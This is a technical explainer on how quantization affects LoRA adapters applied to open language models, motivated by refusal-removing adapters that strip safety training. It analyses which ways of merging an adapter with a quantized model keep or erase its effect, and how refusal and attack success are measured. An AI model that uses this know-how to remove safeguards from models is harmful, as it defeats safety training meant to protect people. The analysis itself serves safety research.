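# Applying full-precision LoRA adapters to quantized open language models

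## What LoRA adapters, quantized models and refusal removal are

A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small file of numbers that changes how a large language model behaves. Publishers often make adapters for the full-precision model its developer released, with each weight stored as a 16-bit floating-point number. Many people who run open models on their own machines instead use a quantized copy, whose weights have been rounded to a few allowed values (16 in a typical 4-bit copy) so that the model fits in less memory. Does an adapter made for the full-precision model still work as intended on a 4-bit copy?

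Whether a full-precision adapter still works on a quantized model matters for safety because some adapters remove refusals. Developers train their models to decline certain harmful requests, and a refusal-removing adapter makes the model answer them. If rounding the weights weakens such an adapter, some of the safety training survives in the quantized copies that people run at home. Otherwise, the same small file removes refusals from both the original model and its quantized copies. The outcome depends a good deal on how the software combines the adapter with the rounded weights.

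### LoRA

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices, and each layer multiplies an input vector x by a weight matrix W. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on new examples) can alter every entry of W, so each fine-tuned version is as large as the model it came from. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the hypothesis that the change a new task requires has low rank, which means that the product of two thin matrices can express it. They froze W and trained only the thin matrices, B and A. If W has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is a small number that the trainer picks. The adapted layer then computes

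h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

which is the same as multiplying x by W + (α/r)BA. The constant α sets how strongly the adapter acts, and dividing by r reduces the need to retune other settings when the rank changes. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so at the outset the adapted model is identical to the base model. For brevity, BA below stands for the product with its scaling already applied.

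A common matrix size in models of around 7 or 8 billion parameters is 4,096 × 4,096, which gives 16,777,216 entries. For a matrix of this size, a rank-16 adapter's matrices B and A have 65,536 entries each, or 131,072 together, which is 1/128 of the full matrix, or about 0.8%. In 16-bit storage, the adapter takes 0.26 MB and the full matrix 33.6 MB. A 4-bit copy of the full matrix takes about 8.4 MB, so a 16-bit adapter adds only 3%.

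An adapter's share of the whole model depends on its rank and on how many layers the trainer adapts. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026) write that adapters are often 1–2% of the model. Hu and colleagues reached a much smaller share with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. By using rank 4 and adapting only two kinds of matrix, they cut the file for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB.

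A LoRA adapter's file is small, but the adapter changes every weight of the matrix it adapts, usually by a little. In the example, the 131,072 numbers multiply out to a matrix of 16,777,216 entries, and in general none of them is zero.

An adapter can stay separate or be merged into the model's weights. Hu and colleagues point out that one can add the adapter BA to the weights W once, store the sum and run the model at its normal speed, then later subtract BA to recover W. This works at full precision, but once the sum is rounded, subtracting BA no longer gives back W.

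### Quantization

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest of a few allowed values. Software normally does this in small groups, each with its own scale, a stored number that converts the rounded codes back into weights. The simplest recipe, as Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, write it, is

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

where N is the number of bits, max|w| is the largest absolute value in the group and Δ is the step, the distance between neighbouring allowed values.

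If the largest weight in a group is 0.08, the 4-bit step is 0.08/8 = 0.01, so a weight of 0.0234 is rounded to 0.02, an error of −0.0034. The 8-bit step is sixteen times smaller, 0.08/128 = 0.000625, so the same weight is rounded to 0.023125, an error of −0.000275. Away from the ends of the range, the error never exceeds half a step, and Lin and colleagues put the average at a quarter of a step.

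The largest weight in a group sets the step for the whole group, so one outlier makes the rounding of the other weights less accurate. Adding a weight of 0.32 to that group increases the 4-bit step to 0.04, so 0.0234 rounds up to 0.04. Smaller groups limit the error to fewer weights but require storing more scales. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) calculates that a 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight, and reduces this to 0.127 bits by quantizing the scales too.

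The main formats differ in where they place the allowed values and in how they limit the harm from rounding.

- LLM.int8() is an 8-bit method from Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, which keeps in 16-bit the roughly 0.1% of feature dimensions that carry extreme values and rounds the rest.
- NF4, the 4-bit format of QLoRA, spaces its 16 levels unevenly, with more of them near zero, where most weights lie; *Fast NF4 Dequantization Kernels for Large Language Model Inference* (2026) gives its group size as 64 weights to a scale.
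- GPTQ, from Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, rounds a matrix column by column and after each column adjusts the weights still unrounded, so that the layer's output on sample inputs stays close to the original.
- AWQ also uses sample inputs, but to find the channels with the largest activations (the signals passing through the model); it scales up the weights on those channels before rounding, which makes their relative error smaller.
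- GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on personal computers, and its type Q4_K_M packs weights into blocks of 256, subdivided into smaller groups with their own scales, while holding some matrices at higher precision.
- MXFP4 stores each weight as a tiny 4-bit floating-point number and gives every block of 32 a shared scale that is a power of two.

Bit counts in format names are approximate. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) lists Q4_K_M at about 4.5 bits per weight, but the documentation of llama.cpp's *quantize* tool gives a measured average of 4.84 on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. The figures probably differ because the basic block type uses 4.5 bits per weight, while the M variant stores part of the model more precisely. "4-bit" can therefore mean rather different amounts of rounding in different experiments.

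Quantization is popular because it saves a lot of memory with little loss of general ability. Kurt tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another Meta model, in 13 GGUF types. The 16-bit file took up 14.96 GiB. The smallest type, the 3-bit Q3_K_S, was 77% smaller and lowered the average score over five benchmarks from 69.47 to 65.49. The score fell most on school mathematics, from 77.63 to 68.31, and barely changed on commonsense sentence completion. None of the five benchmarks measures refusal, so the results don't show whether a model that keeps its general ability also keeps its tendency to refuse.

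### Three ways of combining an adapter with a quantized model

"Using a LoRA on a 4-bit model" can refer to three different calculations. Write Q for rounding, W for the original weights and BA for the adapter's change:

```
Separate loading
  W → round → Q(W), with BA running beside it in 16-bit
  result: Q(W) + BA

Merging before quantization
  W → add BA → round
  result: Q(W + BA)

Merging into a quantized base
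  W → round → add BA → round again
  result: Q(Q(W) + BA)
```

Loading the adapter separately leaves it unrounded. The layer uses Q(W) + BA where the adapter's maker intended W + BA, so the error in its weights is Q(W) − W, the same as in the 4-bit model without the adapter. However, the adapter now acts on inputs that rounding in earlier layers has already changed.

In QLoRA, the software expands each layer's stored 4-bit weights to 16-bit numbers, multiplies them by the input, and adds the adapter's output, also in 16-bit. Leaving the adapter unrounded takes very little memory. In the QLoRA paper, Dettmers and colleagues report 26 MB of adapter weights beside a 4-bit base of 5,048 MB for a 7-billion-parameter model. The model runs slightly slower because every adapted layer does an extra multiplication.

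QLoRA also trains the adapter on top of Q(W), so the adapter can learn to offset some of the rounding error. Training on the full-precision W does not expose the adapter to that error, so QLoRA's results may not carry over to adapters trained that way.

Merging the adapter into the model before quantization produces a single ordinary file that runs without adapter support. Rounding then applies to the sum of the original weights and the adapter's changes, so a change smaller than one quantization step may vanish or come out larger than intended. Merging this way also requires the full-precision weights, which someone who downloaded only the 4-bit copy doesn't have.

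Merging into a quantized base needs only the 4-bit copy and the adapter, but it rounds the weights twice. In *QA-LoRA*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023) explain that the second rounding is hard to avoid because adding BA to the rounded weights moves them off the grid of allowed values and produces a 16-bit matrix again. They warn that rounding this matrix can significantly reduce accuracy, especially at low bit widths.

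In practice, they argue, an adapter can be merged without that second rounding only if it adds the same amount to every weight in a group, because the format's stored offset can then absorb the addition and leave the codes unchanged. QA-LoRA imposes this restriction during training, but nothing makes an ordinary adapter satisfy it.

Someone with a 4-bit download and a full-precision adapter can therefore load the two separately or merge the adapter into the quantized base. Merging before quantization requires the original weights, so it is often done by an uploader who then shares the 4-bit file. Programs use different arrangements, and results from testing one are weak evidence about the others.

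*Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the published methods by whether rounding happens before fine-tuning (as in QLoRA), during it (as in QA-LoRA) or after it. In most of these methods, one team designs both the adaptation and the rounding. In the downloader's case, one person trained an adapter on W and another rounded W, and neither took the other's file into account.

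### Refusal and how researchers measure it

After its initial training on text, a language model has little tendency to refuse requests. Developers train it to refuse by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with polite refusals, usually followed by reinforcement learning that rewards it for declining harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. The learned refusal behavior is stored in the same weights as the model's other abilities. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also filter its inputs and outputs, but a downloaded model comes without those filters, and anyone can change its weights.

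Like any other LoRA adapter, a refusal-removing adapter has two matrices, B and A, for each weight matrix it adapts. Experiments on harmless adapters, trained for arithmetic or summarization, therefore give some evidence of how refusal-removing adapters will respond to rounding. It is uncertain how strong that evidence is, because researchers score the harmless adapters on task accuracy, and refusal requires different measurements.

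Researchers report three quantities. The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model declines. Harmful compliance, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that the model answers with real harmful content. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model declines. Test sets for over-refusal tend to use questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

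Refusal and harmful compliance do not add up to 100%, because a model can also respond to a harmful request with rambling, a vague generality or an answer to some other question. Rounding makes such responses more likely if it damages the model. For example, a model with a refusal-removing adapter might decline 5 of 100 harmful requests at full precision, comply with 90 and give muddled answers to 5. At 4 bits it might decline 5, comply with 70 and give muddled answers to 25. Anyone who looked only at the refusal rate, which is 5% in both cases, would conclude that rounding had no effect. Conversely, a damaged model without any adapter may stop producing recognizable refusals and look as though it had lost its safety training. An experiment that reports refusal, harmful compliance and some test of general ability is much more informative than one that reports refusal alone.

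Test sets are usually too large for people to read every response, so a program scores them. The simplest programs search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". They miss refusals in unusual wording, count an apology followed by full instructions as a refusal, and count gibberish as compliance. A better method is to have a second language model judge each response alongside the request. This model can still rate a response as useful because it sounds confident, and its verdicts vary with its instructions and with the threshold for what counts as harmful.

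In the QLoRA experiments, Dettmers and colleagues had both people and GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, rank chatbots by the quality of their answers. The two rankings largely agreed but disagreed strongly in some cases. The disagreement is a relevant warning, but it applies to refusal only by analogy because the comparison tested chatbot quality.

A judge's consistent bias does less harm when comparing a quantized model with the original, because some of the bias cancels out. The errors don't cancel this way if the judge makes them more often on one model's output than on the other's, which might happen when a heavily quantized model produces garbled text. With 100 requests and a true refusal rate near 50%, the measured rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points from chance alone, so a gap of a few points between a 16-bit and a 4-bit model could be noise.

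## What rounding does to a low-rank change, in theory

Rounding can erase a merged adapter's small change or preserve it, depending on whether the weights were already on the grid of allowed values before the merge.

### Loading the adapter separately

Write E for the quantization error, so that E = Q(W) − W. A layer with a separately loaded adapter computes

(Q(W) + BA)x = (W + BA)x + Ex

The term Ex is the base model's own error, and within this layer rounding neither shrinks nor distorts the adapter's contribution BAx.

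The equation covers one layer and one input. Rounding in earlier layers has already changed the input from x to x + d, so the adapter produces BAx + BAd. A rank-16 adapter on a layer with 4,096 inputs responds to only 16 independent input directions. If d pointed in a random direction, only about a sixteenth of its length would lie in the space those directions span. But d may not be random, and the shifts build up over dozens of layers and pass through the model's nonlinear steps, so the algebra gives a firm answer for one layer but only a rough expectation for a whole model.

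The equation also assumes exact arithmetic. In practice, software may add the adapter's output to a base output already rounded to 16 bits, and a very small contribution can fall below the spacing between 16-bit numbers. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, measured this on a small development model from Nvidia's Nemotron family, where the adapter acted at only 0.4–0.5 times its trained strength. However, their adapters are unusually weak. The change they trained for a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model had a norm (overall size) about 0.009% of that of the weights it modified. A stronger adapter should lose much less.

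### Adapters trained on a quantized base

Because QLoRA trains on Q(W), one can think of each adapter as a sum BA = D + C, where D is the change the trainer wanted and C corrects for that particular base's error E. The adapter file stores only the sum, so a later user cannot separate D from C. The effect of C depends on which base the user loads.

| Base at run time | Weights the layer uses | Effect of the correction |
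|---|---|---|
| Q(W), as in training | W + D + (E + C) | C offsets part of E |
| W, at full precision | W + D + C | C has no error to offset |
| Q′(W), another quantized copy | W + D + (E′ + C) | C fits a different error |

An adapter trained on W has no such correction, so in theory it is the more portable of the two, but it doesn't benefit from C.

A low-rank C cannot cancel much of the error matrix E weight by weight. If the entries of an n × n E were independent random numbers, the best rank-r matrix would capture only about 4r/n of the sum of their squares, or 1.6% for rank 16 and n = 4,096. An adapter can do better on a layer's real inputs, because these tend to concentrate in far fewer than 4,096 directions, and Cx needs to be close to −Ex only for those.

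A test in *Density Field State Space Models* (2026) fits this picture. It trained a rank-16 adapter on top of the frozen, coarsely rounded weights of Mamba-2, a language model without attention layers. An adapter that repaired individual weights would correlate strongly with the rounding residual, W − Q(W), but the measured correlation averaged 0.0001 over 96 matrices. This rules out weight-by-weight repair, and the paper concludes that the adapter instead corrects errors in the layers' outputs. The correlation doesn't show how much output error the adapter removed.

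*LoftQ* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) deliberately builds the correction into the adapter's starting point. An ordinary adapter starts at zero, so a quantized model begins training from Q(W) instead of W. LoftQ computes the residual W − Q(W) and uses its best rank-r approximation as the initial adapter. It can then quantize W minus the adapter and repeat. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the small language model DeBERTaV3 quantized to 2 bits reached 88.0% accuracy with LoftQ and 79.9% with QLoRA, both at rank 32 with evenly spaced levels. At 4 bits, both methods came close to full fine-tuning on this model. Because a LoftQ adapter contains an explicit estimate of −E, it would be poorly suited to the full-precision model.

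It is harder to say how much a mismatch can reduce accuracy. *Scale-QLoRA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains adapters that change the stored scales of a 4-bit model and leave its codes alone. When an adapter trained for the fine scale values of NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit floating-point format, was merged onto MXFP4's power-of-two scales, accuracy fell by 13.0 points on a banking-question test and 8.2 on a news-topic test. Ordinary adapters may lose less, because they change weights, which are less sensitive than scales.

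### Merging into a quantized base

Suppose a weight has already been rounded to an allowed value q, and the adapter adds a change δ. If δ is smaller in magnitude than half a step, the nearest allowed value to q + δ is still q, so rounding again removes the change entirely.

Rounding erases any weight change smaller than half a step, in either direction. These losses do not average out over many weights, because every weight starts at the centre of its rounding interval rather than near a boundary. A change slightly larger than half a step moves the weight by a whole step.

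According to Li, Wang and colleagues, rounding restores the old weights if those weights lie on the grid, the changes are smaller than the distance to the nearest rounding boundary, and the quantizer chooses the same scale as before. They found that the median change in gpt-oss-120B, an open model that OpenAI released with 4-bit MXFP4 weights, was 45 to 200 times too small to reach a boundary.

A quantizer that searches for the scale giving the smallest error tends to keep less of the adapter than a simpler one. The old block of weights is among the blocks it can choose, at a distance equal to the size of the change. If the format can store no closer block, the search returns the old one, so a better search erases the adapter more completely. Li, Wang and colleagues checked 140,000 blocks and found that the unmodified block was the best available match for 99.4% of them.

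The exception is when the quantizer changes its scale. MXFP4's scales are powers of two, so if a block's largest weight grows even slightly past the top of its range, the block's scale has to double. In gpt-oss-120B, adding the adapter doubled the scale of 30.2% of blocks, and nearly all the weights that changed were in those blocks. Re-quantizing the model without the adapter changed no blocks.

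The doubling probably preserves the adapter because of where the old values fall on the new grid. MXFP4 allows the multiples 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 of its scale. After the scale doubles, the old values 0.5 and 1.5 lie exactly midway between two new allowed values, so even a tiny δ determines which way they round. Rounding then amplifies the adapter's change but also adds a lot of other movement. Consistent with this, the component of the weight movement along the adapter's change was larger than the change itself, yet the cosine similarity between the two (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) was only 0.017 over the whole model. The adapter's effect on accuracy mostly survived in this model but largely disappeared in models with finer scales.

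Sixteen-bit weights also lie on a grid, though a much finer one. BF16, the usual 16-bit format, spaces its values at about 0.4–0.8% of a weight's size, so a change must reach about 0.2–0.4% of the weight to alter the stored value. Most adapters easily exceed this threshold, but very small ones do not. Merging an adapter into BF16 weights and saving the result in BF16 is therefore also merging into a rounded base. For the 120-billion-parameter model, Sandha and colleagues report a median change of 1.5% of one BF16 step. Only 2.6% of the weights changed after rounding. The resulting change had 34% of the norm of the trained change and a cosine similarity of 0.26 with it, so only about 9% of the intended change remained in the intended direction.

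They stress that this loss is biased. Whether a weight moves depends on the size of its change relative to the local rounding step, which grows with the weight. Rounding therefore preserves changes to small weights and erases changes to large ones, regardless of which weights matter most for the behaviour. Merging the same adapter into Nvidia's mixed 8-bit and 4-bit release of the model preserved 7% of the adapter's norm and changed no 4-bit codes.

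### Merging before quantization

Full-precision weights usually lie between the allowed values of the 4-bit grid, so a small change can move some of them to a different rounded value. For example, 50 weights might be spaced evenly through a rounding interval 0.05 wide, at distances of 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.049 from its lower boundary. If an adapter adds 0.001 to each, the first 49 stay in the interval and round to the same value as before. The last one reaches the upper boundary and rounds to a value 0.05 higher. The total change after rounding is 0.05, the same as the 50 × 0.001 that the adapter added.

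In general, if weights are spread evenly within their intervals, a change δ smaller than one step moves a share |δ|/step of them, each by one whole step. The average movement is

(|δ|/step) × step = |δ|

in the direction of δ. The change survives on average, however small it is compared with the step. Audio engineers exploit the same effect when they add faint noise, called dither, before rounding a recording, so that sounds quieter than one step are not lost.

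The change survives rounding but becomes noisy, because most weights don't change at all and a few change by far too much. For an intended change δ to a single weight, the standard deviation of the noise is √(|δ| × (step − |δ|)). With a change of 0.001 and a quantization step of 0.05, it is 0.007, or seven times the change itself. The change can be distinguished from the noise only when the layer sums over thousands of weights.

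The merged model's error E′ relative to the intended weights W + BA is typically about the same size as the error E from separate loading. The two errors are also largely the same, since a weight that the adapter doesn't push across a rounding boundary rounds to the same value as it would without the adapter. In theory, merging before quantization and loading separately should therefore give models of similar quality, as long as the original weights are not already on the quantization grid.

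That condition matters for *Scale-QLoRA*, which asserts, without measuring it, that fine-tuning in 16-bit, merging and then quantizing causes the same loss as merging into a quantized base. This follows if the 16-bit file is only an expanded copy of a 4-bit model, but not if it holds the original weights, which are off the grid and so fail the first of the paper's own conditions. Expanding gpt-oss-120B to 16 bits, for instance, leaves its MXFP4 weights on the 4-bit grid, so merging an adapter into that copy and rounding back to MXFP4 is still merging into a quantized base.

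### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe any particular adapter. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.35 and the adapter changes every weight by 0.001, up or down. To make the largest weight an allowed value, the quantizer divides 0.35 by 7 for 4 bits and by 127 for 8 bits. (Dividing by 8 and 128, as in the formula given earlier, makes the steps slightly smaller and changes little.)

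| | 4-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 0.05 | 0.0028 |
| Half a step | 0.025 | 0.0014 |
| Weights that move if merging comes before quantization | 2% | 36% |
| Weights that move if the base is already quantized | 0% | 0% |
| Average change kept, merging before quantization | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Average change kept, merging into the quantized base | 0 | 0 |

Even at 8 bits, merging a uniform change of 0.001 into the quantized base loses all of it, because 0.001 is less than half a step. Real adapters change some weights more than others. If the changes followed a bell curve with an average size of 0.001, about 27% of them would exceed half an 8-bit step, and part of the adapter would survive rounding. At 4 bits, half a step is 25 times the average change, so practically none of it would survive.

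### Why a small low-rank change can outweigh a larger error

In the 4-bit example, the typical rounding error of a weight is 0.05/√12, or 0.0144, which is 14 times the adapter's change of 0.001. Over a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the error has a norm of about 59 and the change has a norm of 4.1. If only total size mattered, the rounding error should hide the adapter's effect.

But total size ignores how the entries line up. A better measure is the largest singular value, which is the length of the longest output that a matrix can produce from an input of length 1. Random errors vary in sign, so they mostly cancel when the layer adds them up. For an n × n matrix of independent random errors with standard deviation σ, the largest singular value is about 2σ√n, which here is 2 × 0.0144 × 64 ≈ 1.85.

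The entries of a low-rank matrix are coordinated, so its norm lies in only a few directions. If the change has rank 1, all of its norm lies in one direction, and its largest singular value is 0.001 × 4,096 = 4.1, more than twice the error's. If the same total change is split equally among 16 directions, each has a singular value of 4.1/√16, or about 1.0, which is below the error's largest. Trained adapters usually have a few strong directions and many weaker ones, so a rank-16 adapter would tend to fall between these cases. At 8 bits, the random error's largest singular value is only about 0.1, well below the adapter's in both cases.

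The value 1.85 is also a worst case for the error. For a typical input of length 1, random 4-bit error produces an output of length about 0.92, spread over all 4,096 output directions, with a component of only about 0.014 along any one direction chosen in advance. Given the input it responds to, the rank-1 change moves the output by 4.1 in the same direction every time, and the 16-direction change moves it by 1.0. For inputs that the adapter ignores, the layer's output differs from the original only by the rounding error, which the quantized model already had without the adapter.

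A similar calculation shows when merging before quantization stops being safe. The weights that cross a boundary add noise relative to the quantized base. In the example, this noise has a largest singular value of about 0.9, compared with 4.1 for the rank-1 change and 1.0 for each of the 16 directions. More generally, for a change spread equally over r directions of an n × n matrix, signal and crossing noise are equally strong when

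|δ|/step ≈ 4r/n

For n = 4,096, this is about 0.1% for one direction and 1.6% for 16. The 4-bit example, at 2%, is only slightly above the second figure. Below these ratios, the change is still present on average, but the random movement of the weights is stronger in some direction than the change is in any direction. These are rules of thumb for random errors and do not predict how a model will behave.

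### Is a change in the "same bucket" lost?

Much of the published theory comes from research on unlearning (training a model to forget particular material). The usual explanation for why forgotten material returns after 4-bit quantization is that a modified weight falls into the same rounding interval, or bucket, as the original, so the two become identical.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the version of this argument that later papers cite. In their example the largest weight is 200, so the 4-bit step is 25 and all weights from −12.5 up to 12.5 round to zero. They write that a change must exceed the step for the quantized weights to differ and, in the example, that 4-bit models reflect only changes above 12.5. The 12.5 threshold is right for a weight that starts at exactly 0, but a weight that starts at 12.4 needs an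 upward change of only 0.1. If the weights are spread evenly, an upward change of 1 moves 4% of them to the next rounded value, 25 higher.

*Forgetting Only What Matters* (Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou, 2026) correctly states that the quantizer masks the update to a weight exactly when the old and new values round to the same number. This depends on where the weight started as well as how far it moved. A change smaller than a step is therefore lost for most weights, but a few move a full step, which roughly preserves the average change. Treating every change smaller than a step as erased applies the rule for an already quantized base to weights that lie between grid points.

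Measurements in *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) allow a rough check of how well the ratio |δ|/step predicts the share of weights that land in a different bucket. Mishra and Mehreen compared a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model before and after unlearning and found an average weight change of 0.0000297, with 83% of weights unchanged. At 4 bits, with a step of 0.268, the ratio predicts about 0.01%. They measured 0.00% with one scale for the whole model and 0.06% with a scale for each matrix. At 8 bits, with a step of 0.0167, the ratio predicts 0.18%, and they measured 0.81% and 1.00%. The prediction is the right order of magnitude at best, and at 8 bits it is several times too low.

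Their step of 0.268 is also much coarser than the steps in common 4-bit formats, which set a scale for each small group of weights. They tested the behaviour of models quantized in such formats, including bitsandbytes, the library QLoRA uses for 4-bit loading. Their finding that over 99.9% of weights stay in the same bucket therefore applies to coarser rounding than the models they tested went through.

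The practical conclusion may still be right for these models. With a step of 0.05, a change of 0.00003 moves only 0.06% of the weights to a different rounded value, which is below the 0.1% at which even a rank-1 change equals the crossing noise. Ordinary fine-tuning also need not concentrate its changes in one direction. The update would survive on average but be too small relative to the noise to matter, which fits the result that 4-bit rounding brought back much of the forgotten knowledge. The "same bucket" explanation is therefore right about the outcome here but slightly wrong about the reason. The difference matters for LoRA adapters because their changes can be both larger and more concentrated.

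In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) merge the adapter before quantization. They expect it to survive because LoRA tolerates higher learning rates (around 0.0001, compared with 0.00001 or less in typical unlearning), because the scaling constant α can enlarge the change directly, and because the trainer can limit the change to selected layers. They attribute the benefit to weights being pushed across rounding boundaries. By the arithmetic above, doubling the change doubles the share of weights that cross, so there is no threshold that the change must pass as a whole. Keeping the change in few directions also helps, even when its size stays the same.

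### Where real quantizers depart from the theory

The |δ|/step rule assumes that weights are spread evenly within each rounding interval. This is reasonable when the step is small compared with the spread of the weights, but not when one outlier sets a large step for many small weights. Suppose an outlier sets the step to 0.05, while the other weights in the group follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01. Nearly all of them round to zero, and few lie near the rounding boundaries at ±0.025. A change of 0.001 then moves only about 0.35% of the weights to a different rounded value, instead of the 2% the rule predicts, and the average change after rounding is less than a fifth of what the adapter added.

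The rule also assumes a fixed step, but merging can change a group's largest weight and therefore its scale. Even a small change in scale shifts all the allowed values, so some weights cross rounding boundaries for reasons unrelated to their own δ. With power-of-two scales the shift can be drastic, as it was for gpt-oss-120B. NF4 also departs from the rule because its levels are closer together near zero. The same change moves a larger share of small weights than of large ones, so the change that survives rounding is still right on average but noisier for large weights.

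GPTQ rounds weights column by column and adjusts later columns to correct for the error in earlier ones. When someone merges an adapter into a quantized base, the part of the change lost in one column carries over to later columns, where it can accumulate until a weight crosses a rounding boundary. GPTQ can therefore preserve changes that plain rounding would erase. Li, Wang and colleagues found that GPTQ recovered most of an adapter's benefit in cases where plain rounding had erased it. AWQ's rescaling changes the ratio |δ|/step by different amounts in different channels.

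The singular-value comparison relies most on the assumption that rounding errors are independent and random. Measurements on quantized models indicate that rounding error is not plain random noise. Errors that line up with one another, or with the directions a model uses for a particular behaviour, could do far more damage than we would expect from the value of 1.85.

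## Experiments with adapters kept separate from a quantized base

Adapters trained on a 4-bit base perform nearly as well as adapters trained at 16 bits, but performance begins to degrade seriously at about 3 bits. An adapter trained at 16 bits also kept its effect when applied to an 8-bit base, which is closer to what happens when someone downloads an adapter and a quantized model separately.

### Adapters trained on the quantized base

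Li and colleagues introduced LoftQ in 2023 and compared it with QLoRA and with ordinary LoRA on a 16-bit base, using adapters on the same matrices for all three methods. They also fully fine-tuned the smaller models for reference.

At 4 bits, QLoRA scored slightly lower than 16-bit LoRA. DeBERTaV3 reached 89.9% on MNLI with QLoRA, 90.4% with 16-bit LoRA and 90.5% with full fine-tuning. The summarization model BART-large was scored with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, on a scale of 0 to 100. It scored 43.29 with QLoRA and 43.95 with 16-bit LoRA on a set of BBC news articles, and 43.42 and 45.03 on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. With evenly spaced quantization levels and a rank of 8, 4-bit QLoRA failed to converge on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, but it converged with NF4 or with rank 16.

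Li and colleagues then quantized two Llama 2 models to even fewer bits and trained rank-64 adapters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With ordinary LoRA at 16 bits, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 36.9% of the problems and the 13-billion-parameter model solved 43.1%. The table gives the percentages for quantized bases.

| Bits | QLoRA, 7B | LoftQ, 7B | QLoRA, 13B | LoftQ, 13B |
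|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35.1 | 35.0 | 39.9 | 45.0 |
| 3 | 32.1 | 32.9 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| 2.5 | no convergence | 31.1 | no convergence | 41.1 |
| 2.25 | no convergence | 26.5 | no convergence | 38.1 |
| 2 | no convergence | 20.9 | no convergence | 25.4 |

In the 3-bit row and the rows with fractional bit counts, the first 16, 8 or 4 layers have 4-bit weights and the rest have 2-bit weights. QLoRA still worked in the 3-bit row, where at least half of the layers were at 2 bits, but failed when three-quarters or more were. In those cases, the rounded model it started training from was already badly damaged.

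At 4 bits, the differences are too small to be a reliable measure of rounding damage. LoftQ's 45.0% on the larger model beat 16-bit LoRA, which should be impossible if rounding only destroys information. Li and colleagues suspect that the 16-bit adapter overfitted its training problems and that coarse weights reduce overfitting. Adding weight decay, a standard way to reduce overfitting, raised the 16-bit score on the larger model from 43.1% to 45.3% but lowered it on the smaller one from 36.9% to 34.4%. A gap of two points in either direction may therefore come from the training recipe.

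LoftQ's advantage at low bit widths comes from choosing the quantized base and the starting adapter together. It alternates between rounding and low-rank approximation to find a rounded matrix Q and an adapter BA that make

‖W − Q − BA‖

as small as possible, where the bars stand for the overall size of the difference.

After one round, Q is the ordinary quantized base, and only the starting adapter differs from QLoRA's. From the second round on, the base changes too, because LoftQ rounds W minus the current adapter instead of W. The adapter is therefore built for that base, and an ordinary 4-bit download would be a different base even if it had the same format and number of bits.

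When Li and colleagues reversed the two steps, so that rounding came last, 2-bit accuracy on QNLI fell from 92.2% to 84.9%, close to QLoRA's 83.8%. QNLI tests whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Five rounds on a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix took only 21 seconds on an ordinary server processor, and the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

Later results for this kind of starting point are mixed. In *On-the-Fly Adaptation to Quantization*, Ye, Tang and Ngai (2025) tested LQ-LoRA, a 2024 method that also builds the starting adapter from the rounding residual. At an average of 3 bits per weight, LQ-LoRA scored 92.1% to QLoRA's 82.9% on SST-2, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, but 74.0% to QLoRA's 81.5% on MNLI. On MNLI it still trailed by almost six points at 4 bits, and the two were nearly equal at 6 bits. Li and colleagues write that they never saw LoftQ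 do worse than QLoRA. LQ-LoRA is a different method, so its losses don't contradict them, but those losses make it doubtful that starting closer to the original weights always helps.

### One adapter for several precisions

If it matters that an adapter corrects for the rounding error of its own base, moving the adapter to another base should reduce accuracy. Ye and colleagues came close to testing this by comparing separately trained adapters with a single shared one.

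The experiments used RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 language model that researchers often fine-tune for classification, and four tests: QNLI, MNLI, SST-2 and QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing. QLoRA trained a new adapter for each quantization setting, while the shared version trained one adapter across several settings at once. The shared adapter took 19 to 35 minutes to train per test, compared with 97 to 208 minutes for the full set of QLoRA adapters.

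Ye and colleagues describe the shared adapter as faster but markedly less accurate, which their results only partly support. With bases in the NormalFloat family, to which NF4 belongs, the shared adapter's average accuracy was 5.06% below QLoRA's on SST-2 and 1.18% below on QQP, but 2.90% above on QNLI and 8.11% above on MNLI. With evenly spaced integer levels, the shared adapter did worse almost everywhere. The table gives QLoRA's accuracy first and the shared adapter's second, in percent.

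| Average bits | QNLI | MNLI | SST-2 | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85.4 / 77.7 | 81.5 / 66.2 | 82.9 / 82.0 | 73.5 / 73.1 |
| 4 | 88.3 / 87.6 | 84.9 / 76.3 | 91.2 / 84.9 | 74.7 / 76.3 |
| 5 | 88.6 / 87.8 | 85.5 / 76.7 | 91.1 / 83.8 | 75.0 / 74.0 |
| 6 | 88.3 / 87.9 | 84.7 / 77.0 | 91.7 / 84.4 | 74.4 / 74.4 |

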